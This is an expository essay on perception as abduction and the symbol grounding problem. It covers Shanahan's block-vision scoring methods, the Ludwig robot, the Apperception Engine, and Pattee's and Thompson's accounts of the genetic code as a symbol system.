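The main example is a photograph of a block on a wooden table. The block's two halves are different colours, and one is almost lost in shadow. An edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in an image's brightness, finds six lines that together outline the top and front of the clearer half.

If the detector's sensitivity is raised for the whole image, it finds the missing edges but also the grain of the table. Shanahan says there are then too many lines to interpret in a reasonable time.

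Two hypotheses could explain the six lines:

- A *short block* ends where the colour changes. This hypothesis accounts for all six lines as edges of the block.
- A *long block* continues into the shadow. Only four of the lines are then its edges, and the other two need a further hypothesis each, that they are marks on its surface.

The short block looks better at first, because it explains the same lines with less. If the block is short, though, its end face should be visible, with a vertical edge running down from the far corner. If it is long, the front edge of its top should continue past the point where the colour changes. The system makes the edge detector more sensitive in just those places. It finds the continuation but not the vertical edge, so it correctly concludes that the block is long.

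The background theory for this example says that a block has six rectangular surfaces in parallel pairs. Each surface is bounded by four lines and may also have lines marked on it. A line produces an edge in the image unless something hides it. Deduction uses these rules to reason from blocks to edges, and abduction uses them in reverse. The theory could also include a sentence such as "one of the green blocks is hidden". Shanahan sees this as an advantage over conventional vision programs, because a suitable reasoning system could let such knowledge influence the processing of the image.

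### Scoring the hypotheses

To compare hypotheses, Shanahan gives each one an *explanatory value* between 0 and 1. Every feature of the image, such as an edge, also has a value, which reflects how prominent it is. If a hypothesis *H* explains *n* features whose values are above a threshold, its initial value is

*V*(*H*) = (mean value of those *n* features) × (1 − 1/(*n* + 1)).

The second factor is larger for hypotheses that explain more features. It is 1/2 for one feature, 3/4 for three and 4/5 for four, so each additional feature raises it by less than the one before.

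His numerical example has six features and a threshold of 0.4:

| Feature | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.20 |

H1 would explain F1 to F4 and H2 would explain F3 to F6, but the two hypotheses cannot both be true. F1 and F6 are too faint to count at first, so each hypothesis gets credit for three features. H1 scores 0.72 × 3/4 = 0.54, and H2 scores 0.78 × 3/4, or about 0.58.

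Feedback then takes the faint features into account. An expected feature gains 0.1 if its value is above a second, lower threshold of about 0.27. F1 passes this test. F6 does not, so it counts as missing, and H2 is penalized for predicting it.

| | Features that count | Mean | Factor | Penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 before feedback | F2, F3, F4 | 0.72 | 3/4 | none | 0.54 |
| H2 before feedback | F3, F4, F5 | 0.78 | 3/4 | none | 0.58 |
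| H1 after one round | F1, F2, F3, F4 | 0.73 | 4/5 | none | 0.58 |
| H2 after one round | F3, F4, F5 | 0.88 | 3/4 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

The values after one round are from Shanahan's paper, but his printed feedback formula does not produce them. The formula adjusts a hypothesis's previous value without averaging the features again. Adding 0.1 to the expected features, recalculating the averages, and then subtracting the penalty gives his figures.

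With further rounds, the gap widens until H1 settles at 0.80 and H2 at 0.00. A hypothesis with four features cannot score above 0.80, because the factor would be 4/5 even if all four had a value of 1. Shanahan admits that zero seems too harsh for H2, which does explain three prominent features, and attributes the score to the thresholds, which amplify small differences. He likens the process to a neural network settling into an attractor. He had not proved that the values always settle, though they did in all of his limited experiments, and he says that the results are quite sensitive to the choice of constants.

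As printed, the formula sets the penalty to the mean value of the missing features multiplied by 1 − 1/(*m* + 1), where *m* is the number of missing features. For F6 alone, the penalty is 0.20 × 1/2 = 0.10. If F6 had been completely absent, with a value of 0, the penalty would have been 0. A hypothesis would therefore be penalized more when a feature it predicted is faintly present than when that feature is completely absent, but it should be penalized less.

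Expectations can also create their own evidence. In the example, F1 gains value because H1 predicts it, and H1 then gains value because F1 has become more prominent, even though the camera has supplied no new data. The only check is that F1 had to start above the lower threshold. A scratch in the right place on the table, with a value of 0.32, would have confirmed H1 in the same way.

### Probabilities instead of scores

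Shanahan himself calls the first measure ad hoc, since nothing justifies its particular numbers, and offers a second based on probability. Each hypothesis now posits one object. If the object fails to explain some piece of data, the hypothesis must add a *noise term*, a statement that this piece of data is mere noise. Suppose that each noise term has the probability *p*, that the terms are independent, and that all objects are equally likely beforehand. A hypothesis that needs *s* noise terms then has the probability

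*P*(*H*) = *pˢ* / (the sum of *pˢ* over all the competing hypotheses).

In the example, the features above 0.4 are F2 to F5. H1 requires treating F5 as noise, and H2 requires treating F2 as noise. Each hypothesis needs one noise term, so each has a probability of 0.5.

Feedback works differently here, by adding to the data. An expected feature counts as present if its value is at least 0.35, so F1 is added. It counts as absent if its value is below 0.30, so the absence of F6 is added too. A hypothesis that predicted an absent feature must then include an *abnormality term*, which represents interference, such as poor lighting, and also has probability *p*.

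H1 still needs only one term, for F5. H2 now needs three: noise terms for F1 and F2, and an abnormality term for F6. With *p* = 0.5, the probability of H1 is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8, and that of H2 is 0.2. With *p* = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01.

H2 keeps a probability of 0.2 under this measure but falls to 0.00 under the other mainly because of how the feedback works. The first measure applies it again and again, so a small advantage grows. The second adds to the data once, and in this example repeating the step changes nothing. The two measures also disagree about what makes an explanation good:

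- The probabilistic measure counts only the data left unexplained. Other things being equal, it rates explaining 99 items out of 100 no higher than explaining one out of two, because each leaves one item over. Shanahan finds the first measure more appealing in this respect.
- The first measure gives more weight to prominent features, whereas the probabilistic one treats every item in the data as equally certain.
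- The probabilistic measure takes the competition into account. A hypothesis with ten rivals gets a lower value than one that is the only explanation, whereas the first measure rates them the same.
- The probabilistic measure allows for the amount of noise. If noise is common, explaining a lot is less of an advantage.

The second measure also handles the scratch on the table better, because a feature with a value of 0.32 falls between its two thresholds and does not count either way. H1 would then need one term and H2 two, so with *p* = 0.5 their probabilities would be 0.67 and 0.33. H1 would still be more probable, but by an appropriately smaller margin.

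But the robot calculates these probabilities as if its list of hypotheses were complete. If the thing on the table is a shoe and the list contains only blocks, the probabilities of the blocks still add up to 1, so the robot could be 80 percent sure of a block that isn't there.

### Ludwig

The vision system was meant for Ludwig, a humanoid robot that Shanahan and colleagues were building at Imperial College London in 2002. Ludwig consisted of an upper body with two arms and a head with two cameras, which could turn from side to side and tilt. They planned to give the first version simple prods instead of hands.

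Ludwig's task was to survey a table of mostly unfamiliar objects, pick out the rectangular blocks among them, and work out where the blocks were and how big. Ludwig or a human demonstrator would nudge the objects, and the robot would keep track of the blocks as new sides came into view. Nudging adds physical action to the loop. When the robot can see only a block's front and top, the block's depth is partly a guess, for instance if something hides the back, and a push that turns the block can settle the question.

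Shanahan and Randell (2004), in *A Logic-Based Formulation of Active Visual Perception*, formalized this in logic, using the event calculus to describe actions and changes and *aspect graphs* to describe shapes. An aspect graph lists the kinds of view an object can present and links the views that turn into one another when the object or the viewer moves slightly. A block has 26 kinds of view, of which six show one face, 12 show two adjoining faces, and eight show three faces that meet at a corner. If Ludwig sees a front and a top and then nudges the object, the block's graph limits which views can come next. A view that the graph doesn't allow would count against the hypothesis that the object is a block.

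Shanahan, in *Perception as Abduction* (2005), then brought the theory together in one framework that covers active perception and the flow of information from beliefs down to sensors, along with three other matters:

- *Incompleteness* is the problem that sensors reveal only part of the world. The Rug Warrior faced it when one point of contact fitted both a small box and a long wall.
- *Attention* determines which data need an explanation. The 2002 paper takes it for granted that some mechanism has already isolated a small part of the image, such as the area around one block.
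- *Sensor fusion* is the combination of data from different sensors. Abduction suits it well, because Γ can contain sentences about a camera image and sentences about a touch on a prod, and a single object can then explain both.

The evidence that the system works on a real robot is thin. In 2002, Ludwig was still under construction, and Shanahan says only that the first experiments with the vision system were "promising". He gives no figures for how often it found the blocks on a cluttered table or reported blocks that were not there. The photograph of the two-coloured block shows well that expectations can correct a plausible mistake, but it is one image, and the rules describe only the kind of object the system was looking for.

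## Whether the robot's symbols mean anything to the robot

When the Rug Warrior robot uses its theory to explain a bump by positing an obstacle, it gives the obstacle a new name, "A". Shanahan claimed in 1996 that this symbol is grounded in Harnad's sense and that it also acquires meaning "through the theory". The first source of meaning is causal contact, since the symbol exists because the robot hit something. The second is the symbol's role in inference, since the background theory Σ links it to sentences about places, collisions and switches.

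### Contact and inference

Inference alone leaves open much of what the robot's symbols mean. If you had the robot's sentences but no robot, you could read them as describing a mirror image of the world, in which "east" means west, each forward switch is the other one, and every left turn is a right turn. The theory treats the two sides alike, so it would fit the mirrored world just as well, and an obstacle on the robot's left could equally be on its right. The scale is open too. A unit of distance could be ten centimetres or ten kilometres, as long as you adjust the robot's size and speed to match. The real robot's hardware settles both matters, because one particular switch is on the left of its body and its wheels turn at a certain speed.

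Contact alone does not determine which cause of a bump the robot's symbol stands for. The causes include the obstacle, the floor the robot drove across, and the person who put the obstacle there. The theory Σ narrows these down because, according to it, a switch closes because of a bump, and a bump happens because an object blocks the way. Shanahan calls incoming sensor data "the end of the line, causally speaking", since a solid object stops the robot and a closing switch does not. A symbol introduced to explain the data therefore stands for something that could have stopped the robot.

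Astronomy has a similar case. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by positing another planet, and observers found Neptune. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet he proposed, which astronomers called Vulcan, did not exist. The two names had much the same role in his reasoning, but only "Neptune" referred to a planet, and it did so even though he had got the planet's orbit wrong. In the robot's case, too, contact determines which particular thing a symbol refers to, and the theory specifies what kind of thing it is.

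This is a reasonable case that A is about the obstacle, but it doesn't yet show that A means anything *to the robot*. In the 1996 experiments A could hardly have meant anything to the robot, because the robot did not use its map to decide where to go. The program also had no obvious token "A". Shanahan applies the claim about grounding to the symbol's "computational counterpart" in the robot, but in the program's grid map an obstacle is a patch of filled cells. The patch's position corresponds to a position in the room, so the patch is not an arbitrary token of the kind Harnad was asking about. The claim fits a robot that reasons with sentences and acts on its conclusions much better than it fits the Rug Warrior.

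By 2005 Shanahan was describing the connection with philosophy more cautiously. The abstract of *Perception as Abduction* describes how low-level sensor data becomes "a symbolic representation of the external world". Shanahan then says that some themes of the theory matter both to engineers and to philosophers of mind interested in mental representation and intentionality. This could be true even if the engineers' robots have no intentionality. The subtitle, *Turning Sensor Data into Meaningful Representation*, is bolder, but it doesn't specify for whom the representation is meaningful.

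### Who wrote the theory

The main objection to the claim is that Shanahan wrote Σ. Its axioms include that no two objects overlap, that an object cannot occupy two regions at once, and that a robot bumps when it tries to move and something blocks it. The robot did not learn any of these from its own collisions. It can introduce the name "A", but its designer supplied the idea of a solid object, so the robot breaks the zero semantic commitment condition.

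Shanahan later made this objection himself, against classical artificial intelligence in general. Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016) complain in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* that researchers typically craft a system's constants, functions and predicates by hand, so the semantics of these symbols is "parasitic on meanings in the heads of their designers". This complaint applies to the predicates "Occupies" and "Blocked", but not to the constant "A", which the robot's data prompted.

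It is less clear that Shanahan gave the robot *meanings*. If he had written "P17" everywhere instead of "Occupies", the robot would have behaved the same way, because the English word was only there for human readers. He supplied a structure that connects switches, motors and maps, and that suits a world of solid things.

Animals also seem to start with such structures. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has argued that human infants begin with some expectations about objects, for instance that objects persist while out of sight. Few people would conclude from this that an infant's thoughts about a ball belong to evolution rather than to the infant. A built-in theory is therefore compatible with intrinsic meaning, at least if infants' thoughts have any.

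But natural selection preserved an expectation that objects are solid because it helped the animals that had it, whereas Σ is in the robot because it served Shanahan's research. If an axiom had been wrong, he would have had to rewrite it, but the robot would have been no worse off. I would therefore base the objection less on who wrote the theory than on whose needs it serves.

### The practical defence

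An engineer could reply that none of this matters, because the robot's job is to navigate. On this view, Σ is a good theory if it helps the robot navigate, and an explicit map helps the designers trace the robot's failures. This is a sensible way to bypass the symbol grounding problem.

In a commentary archived online at the University of Southampton, Sloss (2001) says that the robot "evades" the problem because nobody has to choose symbols for every situation in advance, since the symbols get their meaning from what happens to the robot. If that were right, the robot would have solved the problem, not evaded it. Sloss also denies that the robot is truly intelligent, because it can't decide why it wants to travel to a particular place.

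Explaining success by correct representation does slightly more than bypass the grounding problem. Suppose a robot uses its map to plan a route around obstacle A, but the map puts A one unit too far to the left, and the robot hits it. The mismatch between map and room explains the collision even if nobody reads the map. How the program turns the map into wheel movements determines which rooms the map fits, so the map's correctness isn't just a reader's judgment. But the collision was a *failure* only because the designer wanted the robot to avoid obstacles.

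### Errors and rival maps

If a raindrop closes a switch, the robot can posit an obstacle where there is none. "A" then refers to nothing, like "Vulcan", the name astronomers gave to a planet that turned out not to exist. Taddeo and Floridi's robot could not make this kind of mistake.

Under the 1996 theory, the robot could not correct the mistake by driving over the same spot later, because its map had to explain all the sensor data. Shanahan noted that one could relax this requirement to allow for glitches, and the 2002 vision theory does so with noise terms. With a noise term, a robot can drop A and attribute the closed switch to interference. This is an improvement because data the robot collects later can count against its symbol.

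Infinitely many maps fit the same bumps, which raises a different worry, about what makes A stand for this obstacle. For a single bump, the case of Neptune suggests an answer. If the robot describes A as a small box but the obstacle is really a long wall, A still stands for the wall, and the robot is wrong about the wall's length.

It is harder to determine what a symbol stands for after two bumps. Suppose the robot touches something at (1, 3.5) and again at (5, 3.5), and its map has one wall, A, running through both points. If there are really two boxes, the robot has touched both, so contact doesn't settle which of them A stands for, if either.

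The robot can test its map by driving north along the line *x* = 3. If it gets past *y* = 3.5, there is no straight wall between the two points. A U-shaped object could still join them further back, and the robot would have to keep going to rule that out. Each test eliminates some maps and leaves infinitely many others. The Rug Warrior has no way to tell some of these maps apart. A solid box and a hollow shell with the same outline would stop it at the same places, and both are consistent with Σ.

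The same limit applies to vision. When Shanahan had a program look for the missing edges of the two-coloured block, the result showed that the block was long rather than short. But both hypotheses were about blocks, and the search did not test the axioms about surfaces and edges. Acting lets the robot choose between descriptions in its vocabulary, but the robot cannot replace a bad vocabulary.

People also have rival hypotheses about the things they refer to. Someone can refer to a statue without knowing whether it is hollow, so some uncertainty about A's shape doesn't show that A refers to nothing. It is harder to explain why A stands for a whole object and not just its front surface, since the robot only ever bumps into surfaces. Shanahan's answer has to come from Σ, where an object fills a region and can be touched from several sides. There would therefore be a stronger case that the symbols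 meant something to the robot if it had learned Σ for itself.

### Symbols learned from a game

Garnelo and colleagues took a step in this direction with a simple video game. The player, a plus sign, gains a point for reaching a cross and loses one for reaching a circle. Their program forms its symbols before it plays:

1. A neural network learns to compress and reconstruct 5,000 images of the game's shapes.
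2. The program picks out the places in an image where the network responds most strongly, and treats each as an object.
3. If an object's pattern of responses is close enough to an earlier one, it gets the same type. Otherwise the program creates a new type.

The program then tracks the objects from one image to the next and learns by trial and error how many points to expect from moving toward or away from each type. With crosses and circles in random positions, about 70 percent of the objects it collected were crosses. DQN, a purely neural program, stayed at around 50 percent, which is chance. When the layout was always the same grid, DQN reached 100 percent and the first program reached 70.

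Nobody labelled the crosses and circles, so the types did not get their meanings from names given by a trainer. But Garnelo and colleagues built in what they call common sense priors, such as the assumptions that objects persist and that similar-looking objects behave alike. They also set by hand how similar two objects must be to share a type. The rewards, which the designers also chose, affect only how the program responds to its types. If the similarity threshold had put crosses and circles in one type, losing points would not have separated them.

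### A program that finds its own theory

The Apperception Engine goes further than Shanahan's robot, which started with Σ and looked for a map. *Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) describes the engine as a program that receives a sequence of sensor readings and constructs a theory to explain them. It has to find the objects, their properties, the initial facts and the laws of change. Marek Sergot, who had helped to introduce the event calculus, was a member of the team.

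A small example has two sensors, *a* and *b*, with some readings missing:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, reading | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| *b*, reading | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |
| *a*, theory | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on | on |
| *b*, theory | on | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on |

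The theory that produces the last two rows introduces a hidden property with three stages. Each sensor cycles through stages 1, 2 and 3 in order, and is on in stages 1 and 2 and off in stage 3. At the first step, *a* is in stage 2 and *b* is in stage 1. These few rules reproduce every reading and fill all the gaps. The engine finds such hidden properties, which do not appear in the readings, by searching through larger and larger vocabularies.

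Reproducing the readings is not enough, because many poor theories could do that. Evans and colleagues therefore impose four *unity conditions*, which Kant's account of experience inspired:

- A chain of relations must connect any two objects.
- Every property or relation must belong to a constraint, such as the rule that each sensor is either on or off and never both.
- The facts at any one time must satisfy all the constraints together.
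- Causal rules must link each moment to the next.

In the example, the theory includes a relation between *a* and *b* that no causal rule uses. The relation is there only to satisfy the first condition, which illustrates that a symbol in a successful theory need not correspond to anything.

The team tested the engine on five kinds of task: working out the rules of cellular automata (rows of cells that change according to their neighbours), continuing rhythms and nursery tunes, completing sequences from intelligence tests, combining information from different senses, and keeping track of objects that passed out of view. It significantly outperformed neural networks on all five and matched human performance on the intelligence tests, although each input sequence contained less than 300 bits. When the researchers switched off any one of the unity conditions, the results became noticeably worse.

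The engine still started with a good deal of structure. Its input was already divided into discrete facts, such as "sensor *a* is on". Its rule language had built-in assumptions that a fact persists until an incompatible one replaces it and that laws apply to all objects of a type. For letter sequences, the researchers also told it which letter follows which in the alphabet.

*Making Sense of Raw Input* (Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2022) removed some of this help. In one experiment, handwritten digits replaced the symbols in a sequence puzzle. A neural network already trained to recognise the ten digits might classify an image as "0 or 2", and the engine chose the reading that made the best sense of the whole sequence.

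Their other main experiment used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a man pushes blocks around a grid. The input was a series of noisy images of 20 by 20 pixels, together with the man's moves. The researchers divided each image into 16 squares, and the system then learned how to classify the squares and what rules governed them, both at the same time. From one run of 17 steps, it found twelve rules:

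- Four describe how the man moves.
- Four define new properties, one for a block being pushed in each direction.
- Four describe what happens to a block that is being pushed.

The rules are provably correct for Sokoban worlds of any size. Exact rules are very useful for planning, because a model that is 99 percent accurate at each step has only about a 37 percent chance of getting 100 steps in a row right.

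### What learning changes

These results weaken the objection that designers supply the meanings. Nobody gave the Sokoban system the concept of pushing, whereas Shanahan had to write axioms about blocking. The remaining assumptions, such as persistence and general laws, are closer to the expectations Spelke attributes to infants. Some such assumptions are unavoidable, because a finite set of readings always fits many theories and a learner needs some preference to choose among them. The imposed grid is harder to justify, because it gave the system the boundaries between things. Reducing such help is still a research aim, as in *GRAIL: Autonomous Concept Grounding for Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

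Learning a theory does not by itself determine what the theory is about. The three-stage cycle would fit a pair of lighthouses as well as a pair of factory machines, and the engine cannot check which pair produced its data. The 2021 version does not act, and the Sokoban system learned from moves that came with its data. Shanahan's robot encountered real obstacles, but someone else supplied its theory of them.

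A robot could in principle do both, learning its own Σ and moving around to test it. Its symbols would then be caused by things in the room, play a role in a theory the robot had found itself, and be able to turn out wrong. It would be hard to argue that their content came only from the designer. Sloss's complaint would still apply, because the robot would have no reason of its own to care whether it got past the obstacle.

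## How matter that obeys physical laws can carry an arbitrary code

Shanahan's robot can use "A" as a name because engineers built circuits in which some voltages count as one token and others count as another. Nobody designed the brain, so if it contains symbols, something other than a designer must have turned some of its physical states into tokens.

In *Symbol Grounding* (1997), the philosopher Evan Thompson divides the grounding problem into two questions. The *semantic* question, which Harnad asked, is what determines the meaning of the symbols. The *syntactic* question is how something physical can be a symbol at all. Thompson separates them using two mappings described by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. The first maps physical states to tokens, so that 4.7 and 4.9 volts might both count as the token 1. The second maps tokens to what they stand for, such as the number one.

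Explaining how a token gets its meaning can leave open the syntactic question of how a physical state counts as a token at all. Harnad explained how the token "horse" could become connected to horses, but he assumed that the brain has something that counts as the same token each time, although its neurons never fire in exactly the same way twice. A state can also be about something without being a token. For example, a peak in one of Schöner's neural fields may represent blue, but it isn't a token because its position and connections are not arbitrary.

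Anyone can map physical states to tokens, so the existence of a mapping proves little. Searle concludes that tokens always depend on an observer. Thompson argues that the living cell is a counterexample, because its tokens arise from its own operation and affect what it does.

### Rates, alternatives and constraints

Howard Pattee, who trained as a physicist and studied the origin of life, calls the syntactic question the *symbol-matter problem*. In *The Physics of Symbols* (2001), he traces his interest in it to a question Karl Pearson asked in 1892: if living and lifeless things both consist of moving particles, what distinguishes them?

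Physical laws are *rate-dependent*, because they relate the state of a system to how fast it is changing. For the ball in the two valleys, the position and velocity at one moment determine its whole later path. Symbols are *rate-independent* in that a recipe is the same whether you read it in a minute or an hour, and a gene specifies the same chain of amino acids however fast the cell reads it.

A memory must be able to take different states, but physical laws seem to allow only one outcome once the starting state is given. Pattee first points out that some alternatives have the same energy, so the laws don't favour any of them. A coin can lie on a table heads up or tails up. Similarly, the backbone of DNA can hold its four kinds of base in any order. The energies of these orders are only roughly equal, since some pairs of bases bind more tightly than others, but the differences don't determine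 the order.

A sequence is arbitrary in the physical sense if a different one would have obeyed the same laws. An arbitrary sequence still has causes, including a history of copying and natural selection.

Pattee next explains how a stored sequence can control anything. He uses the physicist's idea of a *constraint*, something that limits how a system can move. The rod of a pendulum keeps the weight at a distance *l* from the pivot, so *x*² + *y*² = *l*². This permanently removes one coordinate, because *x* determines *y* except for its sign.

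The constraint on a car is different. If the car is at (*x*, *y*) and points in the direction θ, its wheels stop it from sliding sideways:

(d*x*/d*t*) sin θ − (d*y*/d*t*) cos θ = 0

At any moment, the driver can independently change only the distance travelled and the direction. But the driver can reach every combination of *x*, *y* and θ by going back and forth, as in parallel parking. You therefore cannot integrate the equation to get a fixed relation among the three coordinates like the one the pendulum had. Physicists call such a constraint *non-integrable*, or non-holonomic.

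Pattee thinks that reading a memory requires constraints of this kind, because they control a motion while leaving alternative configurations available. For example, a slight turn of the steering wheel supplies almost none of the energy that moves a car, but it determines where the car goes. He applies the idea to latches, switches and enzymes. He regards such constraints as necessary for a code but not sufficient, since a wheelbarrow obeys the same equation as the car and carries no code.

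### The genetic code step by step

A cell builds a protein in five steps:

1. An enzyme copies a gene into *messenger RNA*, a chain of four kinds of base, A, C, G and U. Each group of three bases is a *codon*. There are 4³ = 64 codons, which between them specify 20 amino acids and where to stop.
2. The cell also contains *transfer RNAs*, small folded molecules. At one end, each has three bases that can pair with a codon, A with U and C with G. The other end can hold an amino acid.
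3. A loading enzyme attaches the amino acid. Most organisms have one such enzyme for each of the 20 amino acids. It has a pocket that fits the amino acid and a surface that fits the right transfer RNAs.
4. In a large molecular machine called a ribosome, the transfer RNAs pair with successive codons, and the ribosome joins their amino acids into a chain.
5. The chain folds into a protein, whose shape largely determines what it can do.

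Chemistry explains why the codon AAG pairs with the bases UUC. But the codon never touches the amino acid lysine, and nothing about those three bases requires lysine at the other end of the transfer RNA. The loading enzyme makes that connection. If two of these enzymes exchanged their amino acids, the same message would produce a different chain:

| Codon | Bases that pair with it | Usual amino acid | After the exchange |
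|---|---|---|---|
| GGC | CCG | glycine | lysine |
| AAG | UUC | lysine | glycine |

Thompson quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith, who found it hard to see why either code would be better than the other. A 1962 experiment confirmed that the ribosome doesn't check whether transfer RNA carries the assigned amino acid. François Chapeville and his colleagues used an enzyme to load transfer RNA with the amino acid cysteine, then chemically converted it to alanine. The ribosomes put alanine where the messenger RNA specified cysteine.

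The assignment also varies in nature. The codon UGA means "stop" in most of a human cell, but it specifies the amino acid tryptophan in the mitochondria, which have their own genes. The standard code does follow a pattern, though. Similar codons often specify similar amino acids, which limits the damage from small errors. Some codes may therefore work better than others, even though the laws of chemistry permit them all.

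The loading enzymes maintain the code within each cell, and natural selection preserves it over generations. The code's assignments could once have been different, but they are now very hard to change, because a cell that suddenly swapped lysine and glycine would put the wrong amino acid into thousands of proteins and would almost certainly die.

Thompson considers the genetic code syntactic because it is nearly universal, arbitrary, digital and combinatorial. It is digital because small differences between two copies of a codon do not change which codon they are. The cell is not quite a symbol system by Harnad's stricter definition, because it contains genes for enzymes that behave in accordance with the rule "AAG means lysine" but no string that states the rule.

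### A reader that the message helps to build

The loading enzymes are proteins, which the cell builds from genes written in the same code. For instance, the cell needs working lysine enzymes to read the gene for the lysine enzyme. Pattee calls this circular arrangement *semantic closure*. He admits that it makes the origin of life an unsolved chicken-and-egg problem.

Thompson reports that in 1977 Pattee raised the worry that molecules look like messages only because biologists are used to languages, and proposed that a system has a language of its own only if it reads and writes its own messages. This condition, closure, is Pattee's answer to the worry. A cell writes messages when it copies its DNA and reads them when it builds proteins, and cells did both for billions of years before there were biologists.

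The cell avoids a weakness of contextual emergence, which needs someone to supply the context that selects a partition. In a cell, an enzyme's shape sorts molecules into those the enzyme loads with lysine and those it doesn't. This partition is part of the cell's machinery, which persists because cells that have it survive.

### The epistemic cut

Pattee treats the genetic code as the first case of a general division between a symbol and what it stands for, which he calls the *epistemic cut*. Both measurement and control require this division. *Measurement* turns a physical state into a symbol, as when a nurse writes down a temperature. *Control* uses a symbol to produce a physical state, as when a cell uses a gene to build a protein.

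He argues for the cut using a regress argument from the mathematician John von Neumann. To predict what a system *S* will do, a physicist needs its laws and a measurement of its starting state. The measuring device *M* is also a physical object, so the physicist could apply the laws to *S* and *M* together. But the physicist would then need a second device to measure the starting state of the combined system, and a third if the laws were applied to the second device too. The regress ends only when the physicist treats some device as a measuring device and stops applying the laws to it.

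Pattee concludes that laws and symbols need *complementary* descriptions, meaning that both are necessary and neither can be derived from the other. In *The Physics of Symbols Evolved Before Consciousness*, Pattee (2015) gives time as an example. The fundamental laws of motion work equally well forwards and backwards, but running the record of a measurement in reverse makes no sense.

The regress is a good argument that nobody can make a prediction from laws alone, but a weaker argument that the laws leave out something about codes. A complete simulation of a cell's molecules would include the loading enzymes, and anyone who altered one of them in the simulation would find a different amino acid in the proteins. They would need the concept of a code to summarize the result, but they would not have to add any fact to the simulation. Pattee says that the control function disappears into the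 dynamics when one describes the controller and the controlled together. It disappears only from the description, just as a list of the position of every speck of ink on a page leaves out the words that are still printed there.

The biologist Claus Emmeche objected that Pattee separates symbols from rates too sharply. According to Thompson, Emmeche pointed to processes in bacteria whose outcome depends on timing. For example, the RNA that *E. coli* copies from its genes for making tryptophan has two codons for tryptophan near its start. If tryptophan is scarce, the ribosome stalls at these codons, and the RNA folds in a way that lets copying continue. If tryptophan is plentiful, the ribosome moves on quickly, and the RNA folds in a way that stops it. The speed of reading therefore affects whether the cell copies the rest of the genes. But the two codons specify tryptophan at any speed, so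 Pattee's claim holds for the code, though not for everything the cell does with it.

### Whether grounding comes before interpretation

Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist who collaborated with Rączaszek-Leonardi, thinks that a molecule becomes a sign only when something interprets it. To show how interpretation could begin, he imagines a simple chemical system called an autogenic virus. Its catalysts help produce one another, and a by-product of their reactions forms a shell around them. If the shell breaks where raw materials are available, the catalysts spill out and make more catalysts and shell until a shell closes again. *Minimal Properties of a Natural Semiotic System* (Deacon, 2023) describes the break as a sign that the system could be destroyed, and the rebuilding as the system's interpretation of that sign. In later versions, a molecule like RNA acts as a template that affects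 which catalysts react.

In a 2021 reply, Pattee argued that symbols were grounded before anything interpreted them. When a chain of amino acids folds, a sequence of symbols turns directly into something that can act. Folding follows physical laws, so it "leaves no freedom or need for an interpreter", in words that Deacon quotes. Pattee thinks interpretation evolved later, once organisms had something that could come between a symbol and an action. He also warned that Deacon's chemistry becomes more speculative with each step.

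Deacon accepts much of the warning and calls his model a proof of principle. Nobody has made an autogenic virus, though he predicts that people will find similar things in places such as sea water or deep oil deposits. On the main point, he answers that Pattee still has to explain how a molecule can be *about* anything. A wax impression matches the ring that made it, but it represents the ring only to someone able to use it that way. Likewise, RNA is just a delicate, inert chain unless it is inside a cell or an artificial substitute for a cell.

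Folding does seem to be the wrong place to look for an interpreter. Lacková Bennett (2025) notes in *Toward a biosemiotics framework for AI* that the same sequence of amino acids may take different shapes in different proteins, but a chain's surroundings also affect its shape by physical laws. The arbitrary step comes earlier, when an enzyme attaches an amino acid to its transfer RNA. Pattee's reply therefore explains how a chain can do something without an interpreter, but not why AAG stands for lysine.

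The dispute about whether interpretation or folding came first is largely about what counts as an interpreter. Pattee's own 2001 definition of a symbol system included "interpreting structures", along with a set of discrete symbols and an organism in which the symbols have a function. If the loading enzymes count as interpreting structures, interpretation came before folding, but if interpretation requires a choice among responses, Pattee is right that it came later.

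Deacon also seems too generous in describing the break in the shell as a sign. Spilled catalysts react with whatever suitable molecules are nearby, and chemistry explains this completely. The model does, however, describe a system that can fail to keep itself going, which might give its parts a function.

### From cells to nervous systems

Cariani (2001), in *Symbols and dynamics in the brain*, applies Pattee's ideas to neurons, which communicate mostly by brief electrical pulses called spikes. In what he calls a "doorbell" code, it matters only whether a particular neuron fires. In an interval code, the time between spikes matters, so gaps of 10.0 and 10.5 milliseconds signal different frequencies, about 100 and 95 per second. Which code applies depends on the receiving neurons, so two groups of neurons could use the same series of spikes in different ways.

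Cariani suggests that the basins of attraction formed by neural activity serve as the alternatives in a symbolic description. An outside reader had to decide which of the ball's two valleys counted as 0, but in a brain, other neurons can respond differently depending on which basin the activity settles into. These receiving neurons could therefore play the same role in the brain that loading enzymes play in the cell.

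Cariani also compares long-term memory with DNA. Memories can survive sleep, anaesthesia and even coma, when brain activity is very different from when they formed, and they outlast many of the molecules in the brain. In a purely continuous system, small disturbances add up, as they do in a photocopy of a photocopy. A system with discrete states can correct them at each step, which is why people can copy a phone number many times without it becoming blurred. He therefore asks whether lasting memories need a discrete form, perhaps a molecular one.

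All this is much less certain than the genetic code. Cariani likens neuroscience to biology before anyone had worked out how chromosomes carry heredity. His best evidence for an interval code comes from hearing, where the intervals between spikes correspond closely to the pitch people hear. But those intervals follow the timing of the sound, so the code is not arbitrary. A word such as "horse" would be a better test, because its link to horses is arbitrary. A brain that understands the word must make that link somehow, but Cariani doesn't identify a neural counterpart of transfer RNA that makes it.

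### Meaning or only function

A codon has a function, and the cell can translate it incorrectly. Some loading enzymes remove an amino acid they have attached by mistake. This standard of correctness exists because cells that built the right proteins survived, not because an outside interpreter set it.

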